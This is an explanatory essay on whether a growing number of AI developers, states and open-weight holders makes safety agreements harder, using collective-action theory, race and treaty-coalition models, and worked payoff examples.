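# Do More AI Actors Make Coordination Harder?

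## What is being counted, and what counts as coordination

Companies in several countries are building artificial intelligence systems that do a growing share of skilled human work. Many researchers think this carries dangers that no company or government can contain alone. They have proposed agreements among AI actors, meaning the companies, states and other bodies able to build or release advanced AI. The proposals range from shared safety tests to a cap on the pace of development. In September 2026, three competitors who would have to sign such agreements, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, said that development needs to slow down, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). People disagree about whether any such agreement could survive the arrival of more actors.

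On one view, diffusion (the spread of the ability to build or run advanced AI to more actors) dooms coordination. David Hume, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, wrote around 1740 that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share because each sees that the whole project will fail if he doesn't do his part, but a thousand people cannot, because each looks for an excuse to leave the trouble and expense to the rest. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) applies this reasoning to AI and lists the number of players in the race among the causes of coordination failure. The direct solution would be to merge all the most powerful AI development into a single global project, but the same paper argues that this could entrench one body's power permanently. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, raises the more practical concern that a cap on training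 works only if governments can find the chips. Diplomatic pressure or the threat of force might deal with a few states that refuse inspection, but enough untracked hardware in such states would make the cap unworkable.

The opposing view is that the number of actors matters less than who they are. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports on Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise in which teams act as AI companies and governments. In early sessions, the organisers added teams that had neither advanced AI research capacity nor the authority to govern it. Those teams found little to do and tended not to change the outcome. This is weak evidence, since the organisers decided what each team could do, but it fits the way AI chips are made. Several critical steps have fewer than three suppliers, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial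 Intelligence* (2024), and whoever controls one of those steps can set conditions for everybody downstream. Others are hopeful because restraint may be in each serious contender's interest if they all fear the same disaster, however many there are.

The dispute over whether more AI actors make coordination harder is partly about facts, but a good deal of it comes from people counting different things and having different agreements in mind.

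### More of what?

"More actors" can mean more frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current level of capability, or more states that host such companies. It can also mean more holders of open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public, so anyone with enough hardware can run and alter them. Some people mean more agents, the running AI systems that carry out tasks on somebody's behalf.

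These counts need not rise together. Suppose five companies train frontier models, four of them American and one Chinese. The next generation costs so much that two of the American companies give up, and one of them publishes the parameters of its last model. The number of frontier developers falls from five to three, while the number of states involved stays at two. The number of holders of a very capable model rises from five to however many people download it, and each of them can run as many agents as their chips allow.

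Both halves of the example have some support. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that if costs keep climbing towards hundreds of billions of dollars, that trend alone will leave very few actors able to train frontier models. But by Barnett's figures, a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processors to train and only a few to run, and the parameters of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.

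So the claims that AI is concentrating and that it is spreading can both be right, and an agreement might get easier by one count while it gets harder by another. Agents are a special case because only their operators sign agreements. A thousand more agents increase the policing an agreement requires without adding a party to the negotiation.

### Coordination on what?

How much a newcomer matters depends on what the agreement is for. AI Impacts (2016) sorts shared benefits by whose effort determines the supply. Asteroid defence depends on the single best effort, so one capable country can provide it for everyone. Other benefits depend on the weakest effort, on the total of all efforts, on everyone doing the same thing, or on everyone refraining from something, as with nuclear non-proliferation. For each kind of AI agreement, it helps to ask which actors are pivotal, meaning that any one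 of them could defeat the agreement's purpose by refusing. In Hume's example, both neighbours are pivotal, but hardly anyone in the crowd of a thousand is.

Exchanging warnings is the least demanding form of coordination. Two companies that tell each other about a dangerous fault are better off than two that do not, whatever a third does. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) makes the same argument for advance planning in general, saying that even partial coordination reduces uncertainty among those willing to take part, and that it can begin with two governments or a group of laboratories. More members mean more warnings but also more chances of a leak. No single actor's participation is essential unless that actor happens to hold the vital information.

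A common standard has to attract enough users to be worth following. If it only settles a format, such as how companies report test results, a company that stays out mostly hurts itself. But a standard that requires months of testing before release delays the companies that follow it and gives an advantage to a rival that ignores it. Any one competitor close enough to take their customers may then determine whether the standard holds.

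A ban on one dangerous use of AI, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, has to bind everyone capable of that use. Once a capable model is public, that includes everyone who has a copy, and one holder who removes the safeguards can be enough to cause the harm. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* notes how hard it is to detect which computers are running a copy.

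A limit on the pace of development has to bind everyone who could otherwise go faster. At first, that is only a few actors. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a halt to the most advanced training, which would depend above all on the United States and China. It acknowledges that as of mid-2025 neither was worried enough to agree. For a while, a company two years behind the leaders can refuse to sign without undermining the halt. But the number of actors that must be bound grows as training requires less computing power. Barnett collects estimates that the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest of those rates, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 of the same chips in two years, and many more actors can get 11,000. This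 is why Barnett would restrict some AI research as well as large training runs.

Amodei's ranking of possible international agreements by feasibility does not follow the number of actors who must comply. The Los Angeles Times reports that he thinks a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses is the most feasible, joint testing of models before release is harder, and a "speed limit" on systems that improve themselves is harder still. DT Next's *Slowdown feasibility* lists a full pacing or pause as the hardest. Yet the ban requires the most people to comply, and the speed limit requires among the fewest. Amodei is probably ranking the agreements by how willing governments would be to sign them. A government that gives up biological weapons loses little that it wants, but one that gives up speed may lose a great deal. He compares a speed limit to the Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers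 and left each side its deterrent, whereas an expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks slowing AI could prove even harder than those treaties were. The number of actors who must comply and how much each must give up are separate obstacles, but they are often conflated in arguments about diffusion.

### When interests diverge and when they converge

How hard it is to coordinate depends on incentives, which social scientists have a vocabulary for describing. De Neufville and Baum (2021), in *Collective action on artificial intelligence*, applied that vocabulary to AI because they thought the field had paid too little attention to it. They define collective action broadly, as the actions of two or more agents that combine to achieve a result. According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary, *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, their primer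 mainly distinguishes situations where individual and collective interests diverge, as in a hostile AI race, from situations where they converge, as when developers settle on a common platform. Collective action is easier when interests converge. They also consider whether the result depends on one actor or several, and what kind of good is at stake.

The kind that causes the most trouble is a public good, a benefit that the group cannot withhold from anyone, including people who did not help pay for it. (Economists usually add that one person's use leaves no less for others.) Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, contrast a stable climate, which is a public good, with a satellite network, whose owners can refuse access. If two companies sell similar AI models, a disaster with either product would bring public anger and heavy regulation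 down on both. If the first company spends six months making its model safer, both face a lower risk, even though the second has done nothing. The second company is free-riding, which means enjoying a public good while leaving others to provide it. Blomquist and colleagues expect markets to supply too little safety because the company bears the costs while everyone shares the benefits.

Free-riding is hard to sustain between two parties because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the one who contributes can refuse to continue. In a large group, contributors cannot punish free-riders this way without hurting themselves. Mancur Olson's theory of group size starts from this difference.

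In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, though all would do better if all cooperated. In an assurance game, each player prefers to cooperate if confident that the others will, and to defect if not. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) presents a model that can be either game, depending on a single inequality. Two countries race to build artificial general intelligence, a system that can replace human thinking in most tasks. Each chooses either a careful baseline pace or an accelerated one that skimps on safety. The winner receives *A* and the loser receives a smaller benefit, *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. A careful country facing an accelerating one wins with probability *x*, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both lose *c*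 because the resulting system is riskier.

The extra gain a country can expect from accelerating while its rival stays careful is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If that exceeds *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less than *c*, the game is one of assurance. Take made-up values, *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25, which make the extra gain 2. One country's expected payoffs are then:

| Its own pace | Rival's pace | Payoff if *c* = 1 | Payoff if *c* = 3 |
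|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 6 | 6 |
| Accelerated | Baseline | 7 | 5 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 5 | 3 |
| Baseline | Accelerated | 3 | 1 |

With *c* = 1, accelerating is better whatever the rival does (7 rather than 6, or 5 rather than 3), so both countries accelerate and get 5 each, when they would have got 6 each by staying careful. With *c* = 3, staying careful is the best reply to a careful rival. But accelerating is still the best reply to an accelerating one, because the careful country would bear the harm anyway and probably lose the race. So a shared fear of disaster makes restraint possible, but only if each country believes that the other will hold back.

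In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) say that with two companies, each should cooperate if, given the probability that the other will, it expects a higher payoff from cooperating than from defecting. That probability must be above two thirds in the right-hand column, but no probability is high enough in the *c* = 1 column, so the remedies differ. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) notes that a player in a prisoner's dilemma can secure cooperation with a binding promise to cooperate if and only if the other does, while in an assurance game a believable statement of intent may be enough. Repeated dealings help in both games, since a player who cheats can expect retaliation.

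Askell and colleagues name five things that favour cooperation: trust, a large shared gain from cooperating, little to lose if the other side cheats, little to gain from cheating, and a large shared loss if everyone does. The number of companies is not among them, but it could still affect them, most obviously trust. Abraham and colleagues say that they model only two players, but a crude extension of their model shows the effect. It keeps the payoffs for *c* = 3 and assumes that one reckless developer is enough to bring on the harm and that each rival holds back with 95 per cent probability, independently of the rest. Restraint is an easy choice with one rival, but with eight, the chance that all of them hold back is about 66 per cent, just below the threshold for restraint. This is a real mechanism for the diffusion view, but it assumes that the eight decide independently and that any one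 of them could do the damage, and the view's critics reject both assumptions. In the *c* = 1 column, adding rivals makes no difference because cooperation already fails with one.

Practical advice also combines group size with other conditions. In *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, LaCroix and Mohseni (2020) conclude from an evolutionary model that people should try to cooperate in smaller groups, where cooperation requires little sacrifice and the perceived risk of failure is high. If a small group succeeded under those conditions, its success might be due to its size or to either of the other two.

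### What each kind of evidence can settle

The theory of collective action can explain how a larger group might fail, but not how large is too large for AI. A formal model can change the number of racers while holding everything else fixed, which is impossible in a real race, but its results follow from the payoffs the modeller chose. Experiments involve real choices by people or AI agents, though usually for small stakes and among players who don't answer to voters or shareholders. Past treaties and cartels had real stakes, but the number of members was never the only difference between them. Agreements with many parties also differed from small ones in cost, secrecy and how much a member could gain by cheating. The conduct of AI companies and governments up to late 2026 is evidence about the actors in question, but it covers only a few years and includes many pledges too recent to judge.

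## The theory of group size

Before the 1960s, many social scientists assumed that people with a common interest would act together to pursue it. Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that this does not follow, even if every member is rational and wants the same result, because each may prefer to free-ride. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the old view a fallacy of composition because it treats a benefit to the group as a reason for each member to contribute.

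Olson thought that size makes the problem worse. In a larger group, each member receives a smaller fraction of the total gain and so has less reason to pay for any of it. One member, or a handful, is also less likely to gain enough to justify covering the whole cost. And a larger group costs more to organise, because somebody has to find the members, bargain with them over who pays what and keep an organisation running. Olson allowed that the organising cost per member might fall as a group grows, but the total still rises, and the group has to cover some minimum organising cost before anyone benefits.

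He also gave a condition for when a member will provide a good alone. Let *V* be the gain to the whole group, *C* the cost of the good and *F* the fraction of the gain that goes to one member. That member receives *F* × *V*, so it gains by paying the full cost whenever *F* is greater than *C*/*V*.

Suppose ten AI companies would all benefit from a public test for a dangerous fault in their models. The test is worth 100 to the group and costs 15 to develop, so *C*/*V* is 0.15. If the companies benefit equally, each receives a tenth of the value, or 10, and none will pay 15 for the test, although the group would gain 85 after the cost. Now suppose one company has far more customers at risk and receives 30 of the 100. Its fraction, 0.30, is greater than *C*/*V*, and it gains 15 by paying for the test alone.

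If ninety small companies join the group and each gains 1 from the test, the total gain rises to 190 and the large company's fraction drops to about 0.16. But *C*/*V* also drops, to about 0.08, and the large company still gains 30 by spending 15. The newcomers change its decision only if they reduce that gain. If they won so many of its customers that the test was worth less than 15 to it, the large company would stop paying, and all hundred companies could go without the test.

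### Privileged, intermediate and latent groups

Olson called a group privileged if at least one member gains enough from the good to provide it alone, as the large company does here. Such a group can get the good without negotiating. It may still fail if several members would each gain enough to act alone but all wait, hoping another will act first. Olson did not expect them to keep making that mistake.

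A latent group is so large that nobody notices whether any one member has contributed. Its members contribute only if they are compelled to or if they get something that non-contributors do not, which Olson called a selective incentive. Some trade unions made membership compulsory, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that early unions offered cheap group insurance that workers could not buy elsewhere.

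In an intermediate group, no member would pay the whole cost, but members notice when one of them stops paying. The ten equal companies are in this position. Any two of them could split the cost of the test, paying 7.5 each to gain 10, and each would know that if it pulled out, the other would too. But the ten might spend years arguing over which two should pay, since the other eight would get the test for nothing. Olson concluded that theory alone could not predict what such a group would do.

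Frontier developers look like an intermediate group for most purposes, because there are few of them and each watches the others' releases closely. People who have downloaded an open-weight model are much closer to a latent group.

The boundary depends on information as well as numbers. Olson judged whether a contribution was noticeable by what a group's members actually know about one another, so a group that publishes who has contributed and who hasn't can expose shirking that members would otherwise miss. He doubted that groups could do much else to make their members' actions more noticeable. For AI, though, better information would make a large difference. If inspectors could reliably find every big training run, fifty companies might watch one another as closely as five do now.

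Another possible remedy is a conditional pledge. A critic suggested to Olson that a large organisation could ask its members to pledge contributions, and go ahead with the project only if all or nearly all of them did. Olson replied that if the rule allowed a few members not to pledge, each would hope to be one of them, and that if it allowed none, each could hold out for a bribe. This objection seems much stronger for a hundred signatories than for four or five. In a small agreement, a company that would lose heavily from a collapse takes a serious risk by threatening to cause one, but among a hundred companies somebody is likely to try.

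### What a dominant member will pay for

One very large member does not solve the whole problem, because that member normally buys less than the group would want. Suppose the companies can improve their test in five stages, each costing 15, and the stages are worth 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20 to the group, in that order. Every stage is worth more to the group than it costs. The company that receives 30 per cent of the gain gets 30, 24, 18, 12 and 6 from them, so it pays for only the first three. A company that receives 10 per cent would get only 10 from the first stage, so it pays for nothing.

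Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, and suggested that it might explain why large countries carry a disproportionate share of the costs of NATO and the United Nations. The large member has little power to bargain its share down. It can threaten to contribute less unless the others contribute more, but they have little reason to believe it, because it would lose the most from a smaller supply. For AI, this qualifies the hope that a dominant company or state could make the number of actors irrelevant. Such an actor may well provide some safety for everyone, but it will decide how much is enough based on its own losses rather than everyone's.

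Olson's evidence that small groups work better was fairly thin. He cited a study by John James of committees at a large bank, where those that took action averaged 6.5 members and those that did not averaged 14. But the bank's secretary told James that committees should be small when you want action and larger when you want opinions. The bank had evidently chosen small committees when it wanted action, so the figures are better evidence of its managers' beliefs about size than of the effects of size. Olson also cited experiments in which groups of five boys generally outperformed groups of twelve. These avoid this selection problem, but they have little to do with whether companies will pay for something their rivals can enjoy for free.

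### Whether newcomers dilute the benefit

The ninety small companies made no difference in the worked example because they took nothing from the large one. Oliver and Marwell (1988), in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, argue that Olson's conclusion depends on whether added members take from the others, and that it is clearly right only for goods whose cost rises in proportion to the number of people who share them.

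They give the example of university staff who can buy computer terminals with their research grants but have to share them with the whole department. One more terminal raises each person's access by a tenth in a department of ten and by a hundredth in a department of a hundred. If a terminal costs $500, a member of the small department will buy one only if full access is worth more than $5,000 to her, and a member of the large department only if it is worth more than $50,000. In this example the larger group does worse, as Olson said.

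A bridge is different because it costs the same however many people cross it, until it gets crowded. Oliver and Marwell apply the same reasoning to a computer centre that wants to join BITNET, an early academic network. Suppose one user in a hundred is willing and able to pay the entire fee. The chance that a centre with *n* users includes at least one such person is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10 per cent for ten users, 63 per cent for a hundred and close to 100 per cent for a thousand.

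Larger groups may even need fewer contributors. In another of Oliver and Marwell's examples, the users of a computer centre want a $125 software package, and the average user would give $5. If everyone would give $5, it takes 25 people to buy the package, whatever the size of the group. But if some would give much more than others, a larger group is likely to contain more of these generous people. With the moderately unequal distribution that Oliver and Marwell chose, 15 people are enough in a group of 100, 9 in a group of 1,000 and 7 in a group of 10,000. They call these people the critical mass, and argue that success depends on whether they can find one another. That should be easier in frontier AI, where most of the people who could pay for shared safety work already know each other.

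By the same arithmetic, a larger group is more likely to contain at least one reckless actor. This is why restraint was no longer worth the risk with eight rivals in the extension of Abraham and colleagues' model.

Olson anticipated part of the objection. He conceded in a footnote that if millions of people joined a small group and the cost of its good did not change, the original provider would still have reason to pay. He thought the case had no practical importance, and added that the amount provided would fall absurdly short of what millions would want. Yet, as Oliver and Marwell point out, he had also written that most of the goods in his book could serve more people without a proportionate rise in cost. They agree with him that a good may cost more than any member is willing to pay, but they attribute this to the cost of the good rather than the number of people who would share it.

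Chamberlin (1974), in *Provision of Collective Goods As a Function of Group Size*, distinguished the total amount a group provides from how far that amount falls short of the ideal. A larger group may fall further short and still provide more in total than a smaller one. Twenty companies might fund more public safety research than ten, but a smaller share of the research worth funding. Chamberlin found that Olson was wrong to expect larger groups to provide less in general, because the total can rise when new members do not reduce what existing members enjoy.

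Esteban and Ray (2001) went further by modeling groups that compete for a prize, as lobbies do. They found that a larger group can be more effective even if its members must divide the prize, provided that the burden on each member rises steeply enough with effort. If the tenth hour of work is much more burdensome than the first, ten people who work one hour each bear a smaller total burden than one person who works ten. But the model assumes that a very small contribution is almost no burden. If taking part at all requires a lawyer and a compliance department, spreading the work over many members loses much of its advantage.

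Most real benefits lie somewhere between the bridge and the terminals. Suppose each member gets the group's total effort divided by *n* to the power of 0.1, a slight dilution. Going from three members to ten reduces the return on each contribution by about 11 per cent, while going from ten to ten thousand halves it. In standard models, even slight dilution eventually shrinks the supply if a group keeps growing, but it would hardly matter among a handful of frontier developers.

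The effect of an additional AI actor depends on what the actors share. A published method for detecting deception in a model remains just as useful to its inventor after a hundred companies adopt it. An international inspectorate with a fixed staff gives each site less attention whenever a new one opens. And if actors agree to delay a profitable product, a newcomer can take the customers who are waiting for it.

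Olson distinguished between inclusive and exclusive goods. A group seeks an inclusive good when newcomers can share it without taking much from existing members. Companies lobbying for a tax cut, for example, want as many allies as possible. A group seeks an exclusive good when one member's gain is another's loss. When the same companies try to keep prices high, they want as few rivals in the market as possible. AI companies could likewise welcome newcomers to a scheme for reporting accidents but fear them in an agreement to slow down.

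Olson argued that an agreement over an exclusive good usually needs nearly every firm in the market to join, because one firm outside it can expand until it has taken all the benefit. Each firm therefore has extraordinary power to hold out for better terms. He allowed an exception if the outsider's costs rise steeply as it expands. A shortage of chips could cause this in AI. A company that refuses to slow down but cannot get enough hardware to serve its rivals' customers would hurt the agreement without necessarily destroying it.

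### What repeated dealings change

Whether a larger group needs more patience for the threat of retaliation to keep its members honest also depends on the kind of good.

Suppose members choose in every round whether to cooperate, everyone sees what everyone else did, and a single defection ends cooperation for good. Let *δ* be the weight a member puts on a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now. It is less than 1 if the member is impatient or thinks there may not be a next round. Cooperation can last if no member gains more by defecting once than it loses afterwards.

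Take a good that newcomers do not dilute. A contribution costs 1 and returns *m* to every member. Because *m* is less than 1, nobody gains by contributing alone, but *nm* is more than 1, so all *n* members gain if everyone contributes. A member who keeps cooperating receives *nm* − 1 in every round, which is worth (*nm* − 1)/(1 − *δ*) today. A member who cheats collects (*n* − 1)*m* from the others once and nothing after that. Cooperating is at least as good if

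*δ* ≥ (1 − *m*) / ((*n* − 1)*m*).

The required weight falls as the group grows, because each member of a larger group has more to lose when cooperation ends. If *m* is 0.4, the weight is 0.75 for three members and 0.17 for ten.

Now suppose that each contribution returns a fixed total, *r*, which the members divide equally. Each of them gets *r*/*n*, and putting that in place of *m* gives

*δ* ≥ (*n* − *r*) / ((*n* − 1)*r*).

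The required weight rises with *n*, but only towards 1/*r*. If *r* is 1.2, the total return on a contribution in the group of three above, the weight is the same 0.75 for three members and 0.81 for ten. It never exceeds 0.83, however large the group.

A price cartel is harder to sustain. Suppose *n* identical firms share a profit of *P* equally in each round. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes almost all of *P* once, and the price war that follows leaves nobody with any profit. Staying in the cartel is worth *P*/(*n*(1 − *δ*)), so it holds if

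*δ* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

The table gives the minimum weight on the future for each case.

| Members | Undiluted good, *m* = 0.4 | Divided good, *r* = 1.2 | Price cartel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.99 |

An agreement among AI companies to delay their products is much like a cartel, since a company that breaks it can take the others' customers. The companies may also place a low weight on the future. If they see a 30 per cent chance that somebody will win the race for good before the next round, that weight can be at most 0.7. A cartel of three firms could still hold together at 0.7, but a cartel of four could not, because it needs 0.75. Ten companies could hold together at a weight below 0.7 if they shared a good that is not diluted as more companies share it.

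Cooperation is harder when the players know which round is the last. A rational player defects in that round because there is no future cooperation to lose. If everyone expects this, they also defect in the round before, and so on back to the first. A lecture note on Olson from MIT OpenCourseWare adds that doubt about whether the others are fully rational can sustain cooperation until near the end, though cooperation may also fail from the start. Similarly, players patient enough to meet the thresholds in the table can cooperate, but they may still fail to do so.

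The encouraging figures for large groups also depend on a threat to end cooperation, which the members may not want to carry out. If one of three members stops contributing when *m* is 0.4, the other two would get back only 0.8 each for a contribution of 1, so they would do better to stop too. If one of ten stops, the other nine can still make 2.6 each per round by carrying on, and they would lose all of that if they ended cooperation. But if they carry on, the defector gets 3.6 a round, more than the 3.0 it got as a contributor, and the others will notice that it gained by defecting. The same difficulty with punishing free-riders appeared in Hume's meadow, and it is central to the theory of treaty coalitions.

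All three thresholds assume perfect monitoring, which is harder to defend as the number of actors grows. If the ten members notice a defection only one time in ten, the minimum weight for the undiluted good rises from 0.17 to 0.67. False alarms can also end an agreement, and they tend to do so sooner in larger groups. Suppose that in each round there is a 2 per cent chance that the group wrongly concludes that a given member has cheated. If one apparent defection ends the agreement, an agreement among three honest members lasts about 17 rounds on average, and one among ten lasts between five and six. The members could agree to forgive a first offence or to suspend cooperation for only a few rounds, but these milder punishments would deter cheating less.

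### Whose effort counts

Most of the examples so far are goods that depend on the sum of the members' contributions. In 1983, the economist Jack Hirshleifer compared such goods with the kinds mentioned earlier, which depend on the best effort, like asteroid defence, or on the weakest link, like a sea wall that lets the water in at its lowest point.

Adding members affects best-effort and weakest-link goods in opposite ways. Suppose each member's effort is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, independently of the others. With two members, the best effort averages 67 and the weakest 33. With ten, the best averages 91 and the weakest 9. The average sum rises from 100 to 500. Under these assumptions, diffusion helps with anything that needs one outstanding success and hurts anything that needs everyone to be careful.

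But members choose their efforts partly in response to one another. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985), a correction to Hirshleifer's earlier article, describes two people supplying a weakest-link good. Neither will do more than the other, because the excess would be wasted. They match each other's effort up to the point where the less willing of the two would stop even if the other did more. A member who slacks off reduces its own benefit as well as everyone else's, so members have little opportunity to free-ride.

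Only the largest contribution to a best-effort good counts, so each member would rather let somebody else make it. Suppose that a safety method would be worth 30 to each company, that any one of them could develop it for 15, and that they cannot discuss who should. If they all act with the same probability, set so that each is indifferent between acting and waiting, the chance that nobody acts is 25 per cent with two companies and 46 per cent with ten. The larger group fails more often because its members don't know who will go first, although any one of them would gain by doing the work. Talking to each other could solve this problem. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, report that free-riding in the laboratory was greatest for best-effort goods and least for weakest-link ones.

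When members contributing to a weakest-link good know only their own costs, each has to guess how much the least willing member will do, and any effort beyond that is wasted. Barbieri and Malueg show in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information* that this uncertainty can lead to several different outcomes, even when the participants start out alike, and that the best of these outcomes is still inefficient.

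Some AI safety goals fit these categories fairly well. Collecting accident reports is close to a sum, since every report adds to what researchers can learn. Finding a way to make a model reliably follow its instructions is closer to a best-effort good if the discoverer publishes it. Preventing the theft of a dangerous model is largely a weakest-link problem when several companies hold models of similar capability, because a thief only has to break into the least secure company.

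A goal can also fall into different categories at different stages. One laboratory may be enough to discover a safety method, but every developer with a dangerous model has to use it. More developers would then make the discovery more likely but reduce the chance that everyone who needs the method uses it.

Hirshleifer allowed for cases between the sum and the weakest link, in which every contribution counts but the smallest ones count most. Computer security is probably one of these cases. Better protection at the strongest company still prevents some thefts, but fewer than the same money would prevent at the weakest. The stronger companies may therefore do better to pay for the weakest one's security than to improve their own.

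A limit on the pace of development looks like a weakest-link good, since the capable actor who slows down least sets the pace. But Hirshleifer's reassuring result holds only if a member who does less gains nothing but the effort it saves. A company that breaks the limit may also win its rivals' customers or a military contract. In the worst case, the incentives resemble those in a passage from Vilfredo Pareto quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If everyone but one person refrains from some act, the community loses very little, and the one who goes ahead gains far more than his share of that loss. In AI, however, the loss from one defector might be enormous. Whether that deters the defector depends on how much of the loss it expects to suffer compared with what it hopes to win.

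## The theory of clubs and treaties

A government can compel the companies within its borders to follow a rule, but no authority can do the same to governments. States can refuse to sign a treaty, and they can usually withdraw from one they have signed. Treaty designers therefore have to work out how many parties a treaty needs to achieve anything, and how many will stay when they are free to leave, which is often a smaller number.

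### The smallest group that gains

Around 1970, many professional hockey players did not wear helmets, partly because they believed helmets would put them at a disadvantage. Schelling used this example in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* to introduce a large class of either-or choices in which each person's result depends on how many others choose the same way. In some of these, a group of a certain size, *k*, can come out ahead by cooperating even if everyone else free-rides. When *k* is one, the whole group is privileged in Olson's sense.

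Snidal, in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory* (1985), applied this idea to states. Many scholars believed that international cooperation needed a hegemon, a dominant state such as the United States after 1945, and would decay as that state declined. Snidal separated a benevolent version of the theory, in which the hegemon provides goods that everyone enjoys, from a coercive version, in which it makes the others contribute. Both versions assume that the other states cannot act collectively, but he thought they probably could. If a few middling states are enough to form a group of size *k*, they can take over from the hegemon, and the world may even be better off.

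The safety test from the previous section shows how. A company that received 30 per cent of the benefit paid for three of the five stages, at 15 each. Suppose that company shrinks until it and two rivals each receive 20 per cent. Each would pay for only two stages if it acted alone, because the third, worth 60 to the whole group, would return 12 to a company that spent 15. If the three act together, they receive 60 per cent of the benefit, so the fourth stage, worth 40 to the whole group, is worth 24 to them. They therefore pay for four stages, and everyone gets a test with one more stage than the dominant company would have paid for.

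Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, accepted Snidal's conclusion but not his argument for it, and built another model to support it. *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony* may offer a real case. It argues that the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, replaced the United States as the stabiliser of the world economy from the mid-1970s. But it also holds that economic power remained concentrated throughout, so this example of a few strong states replacing one does not show that many weaker states could do the same.

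A group that can gain by acting together may still break up. If one of the three companies stopped paying, the other two would still receive 40 per cent of the benefit, and the fourth stage would be worth 16 to them. They would still pay 15 for it, so the company that left would get all four stages for nothing.

### How many members an agreement can hold

*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) studies treaties that no third party can enforce. An agreement is self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. A simplified case shows how much these conditions limit the number of members.

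Suppose each party either holds back from some dangerous activity or doesn't. Holding back costs a party 2.5 and gives every party, itself included, a benefit of 1. (This is the undiluted good from the previous section, with all the numbers multiplied by 2.5.)

| Parties holding back | Net gain to each of them | Gain to each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
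| 4 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5 |

A group of three is stable, with each member netting 0.5. If one leaves, the other two would each lose 0.5 by continuing, so they stop, and the leaver gets nothing. A group of four is unstable because if one member leaves, the other three still gain by continuing, and the leaver gets 3 instead of 1.5. For the same reason, no outsider wants to become the fourth member.

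In this calculation, the agreement has three members regardless of how many parties exist. With five parties, it secures 60 per cent of what full cooperation would be worth, but with 190 it secures only 1.6 per cent. On this theory, diffusion does not prevent an agreement but reduces the share of parties it covers. Barrett likewise concluded that such treaties can do little when many countries share the resource.

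For other numbers, the size of a stable agreement is the cost of holding back divided by the benefit to each party, rounded up. Suppose the benefit is 1. If the cost is 9.5, ten members can hold together, but each gains only 0.5 overall. If the cost is 1.5, the agreement can hold only two members, because a third could leave and the other two would still hold back. An invention that lowers the cost of restraint could therefore shrink an agreement. If the cost falls below 1, though, every party holds back without any agreement.

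*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) finds the same pattern when countries choose how much to restrain themselves rather than whether to. In its basic model, each coalition sets a carbon price, a charge on every ton of carbon dioxide, that reflects the damage to all its members. Each new member pushes the price up, which makes leaving more attractive. Only coalitions of two or three members are stable, however many countries there are. Ten identical countries would form five pairs, and the average carbon price would be a fifth of the ideal.

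Members who deal with each other repeatedly can threaten to end cooperation after any violation, but they may not want to carry out the threat. Barrett's second model therefore requires a repeated agreement to be renegotiation-proof, which means that after a violation the members must not all prefer to forgive it and start again. In the worked case, suppose an offender has to make amends by holding back alone for one round. In an agreement of three, each of the other two gets 1 in that round instead of the usual 0.5, so they have no reason to forgive. In an agreement of four, the others would also get 1, but normal cooperation is worth 1.5 to each member. All four would rather forgive, so each has little reason not to cheat.

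A more selective punishment can sustain a larger agreement. Suppose ten parties hold back and one of them cheats. In the next round the offender holds back again, two members named in advance stop holding back, and the other seven continue to hold back. The two get 8 each instead of 7.5, so they will insist on the punishment. The offender gains 1.5 by cheating and then loses 2, which is enough to deter a party that gives the next round at least 0.75 times the weight of the current one. So three members is not an absolute limit. But the seven who did nothing wrong also lose 2 each, and in an agreement about AI the punishment would be two more developers resuming the dangerous work.

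### When it matters who stays out

An agreement that covers a small fraction of the world's AI actors may still cover most of the danger. Nordhaus calculates for greenhouse gases that, if countries differ only in size and have no agreement, the average carbon price equals the ideal price multiplied by the sum of the squares of the countries' shares of world output. Ten equal countries would therefore charge a tenth of the ideal price. Countries' actual shares give about 12 per cent, so the world's nearly 200 countries free-ride about as badly as eight equal ones would, and adding another fifty tiny countries would barely change the result.

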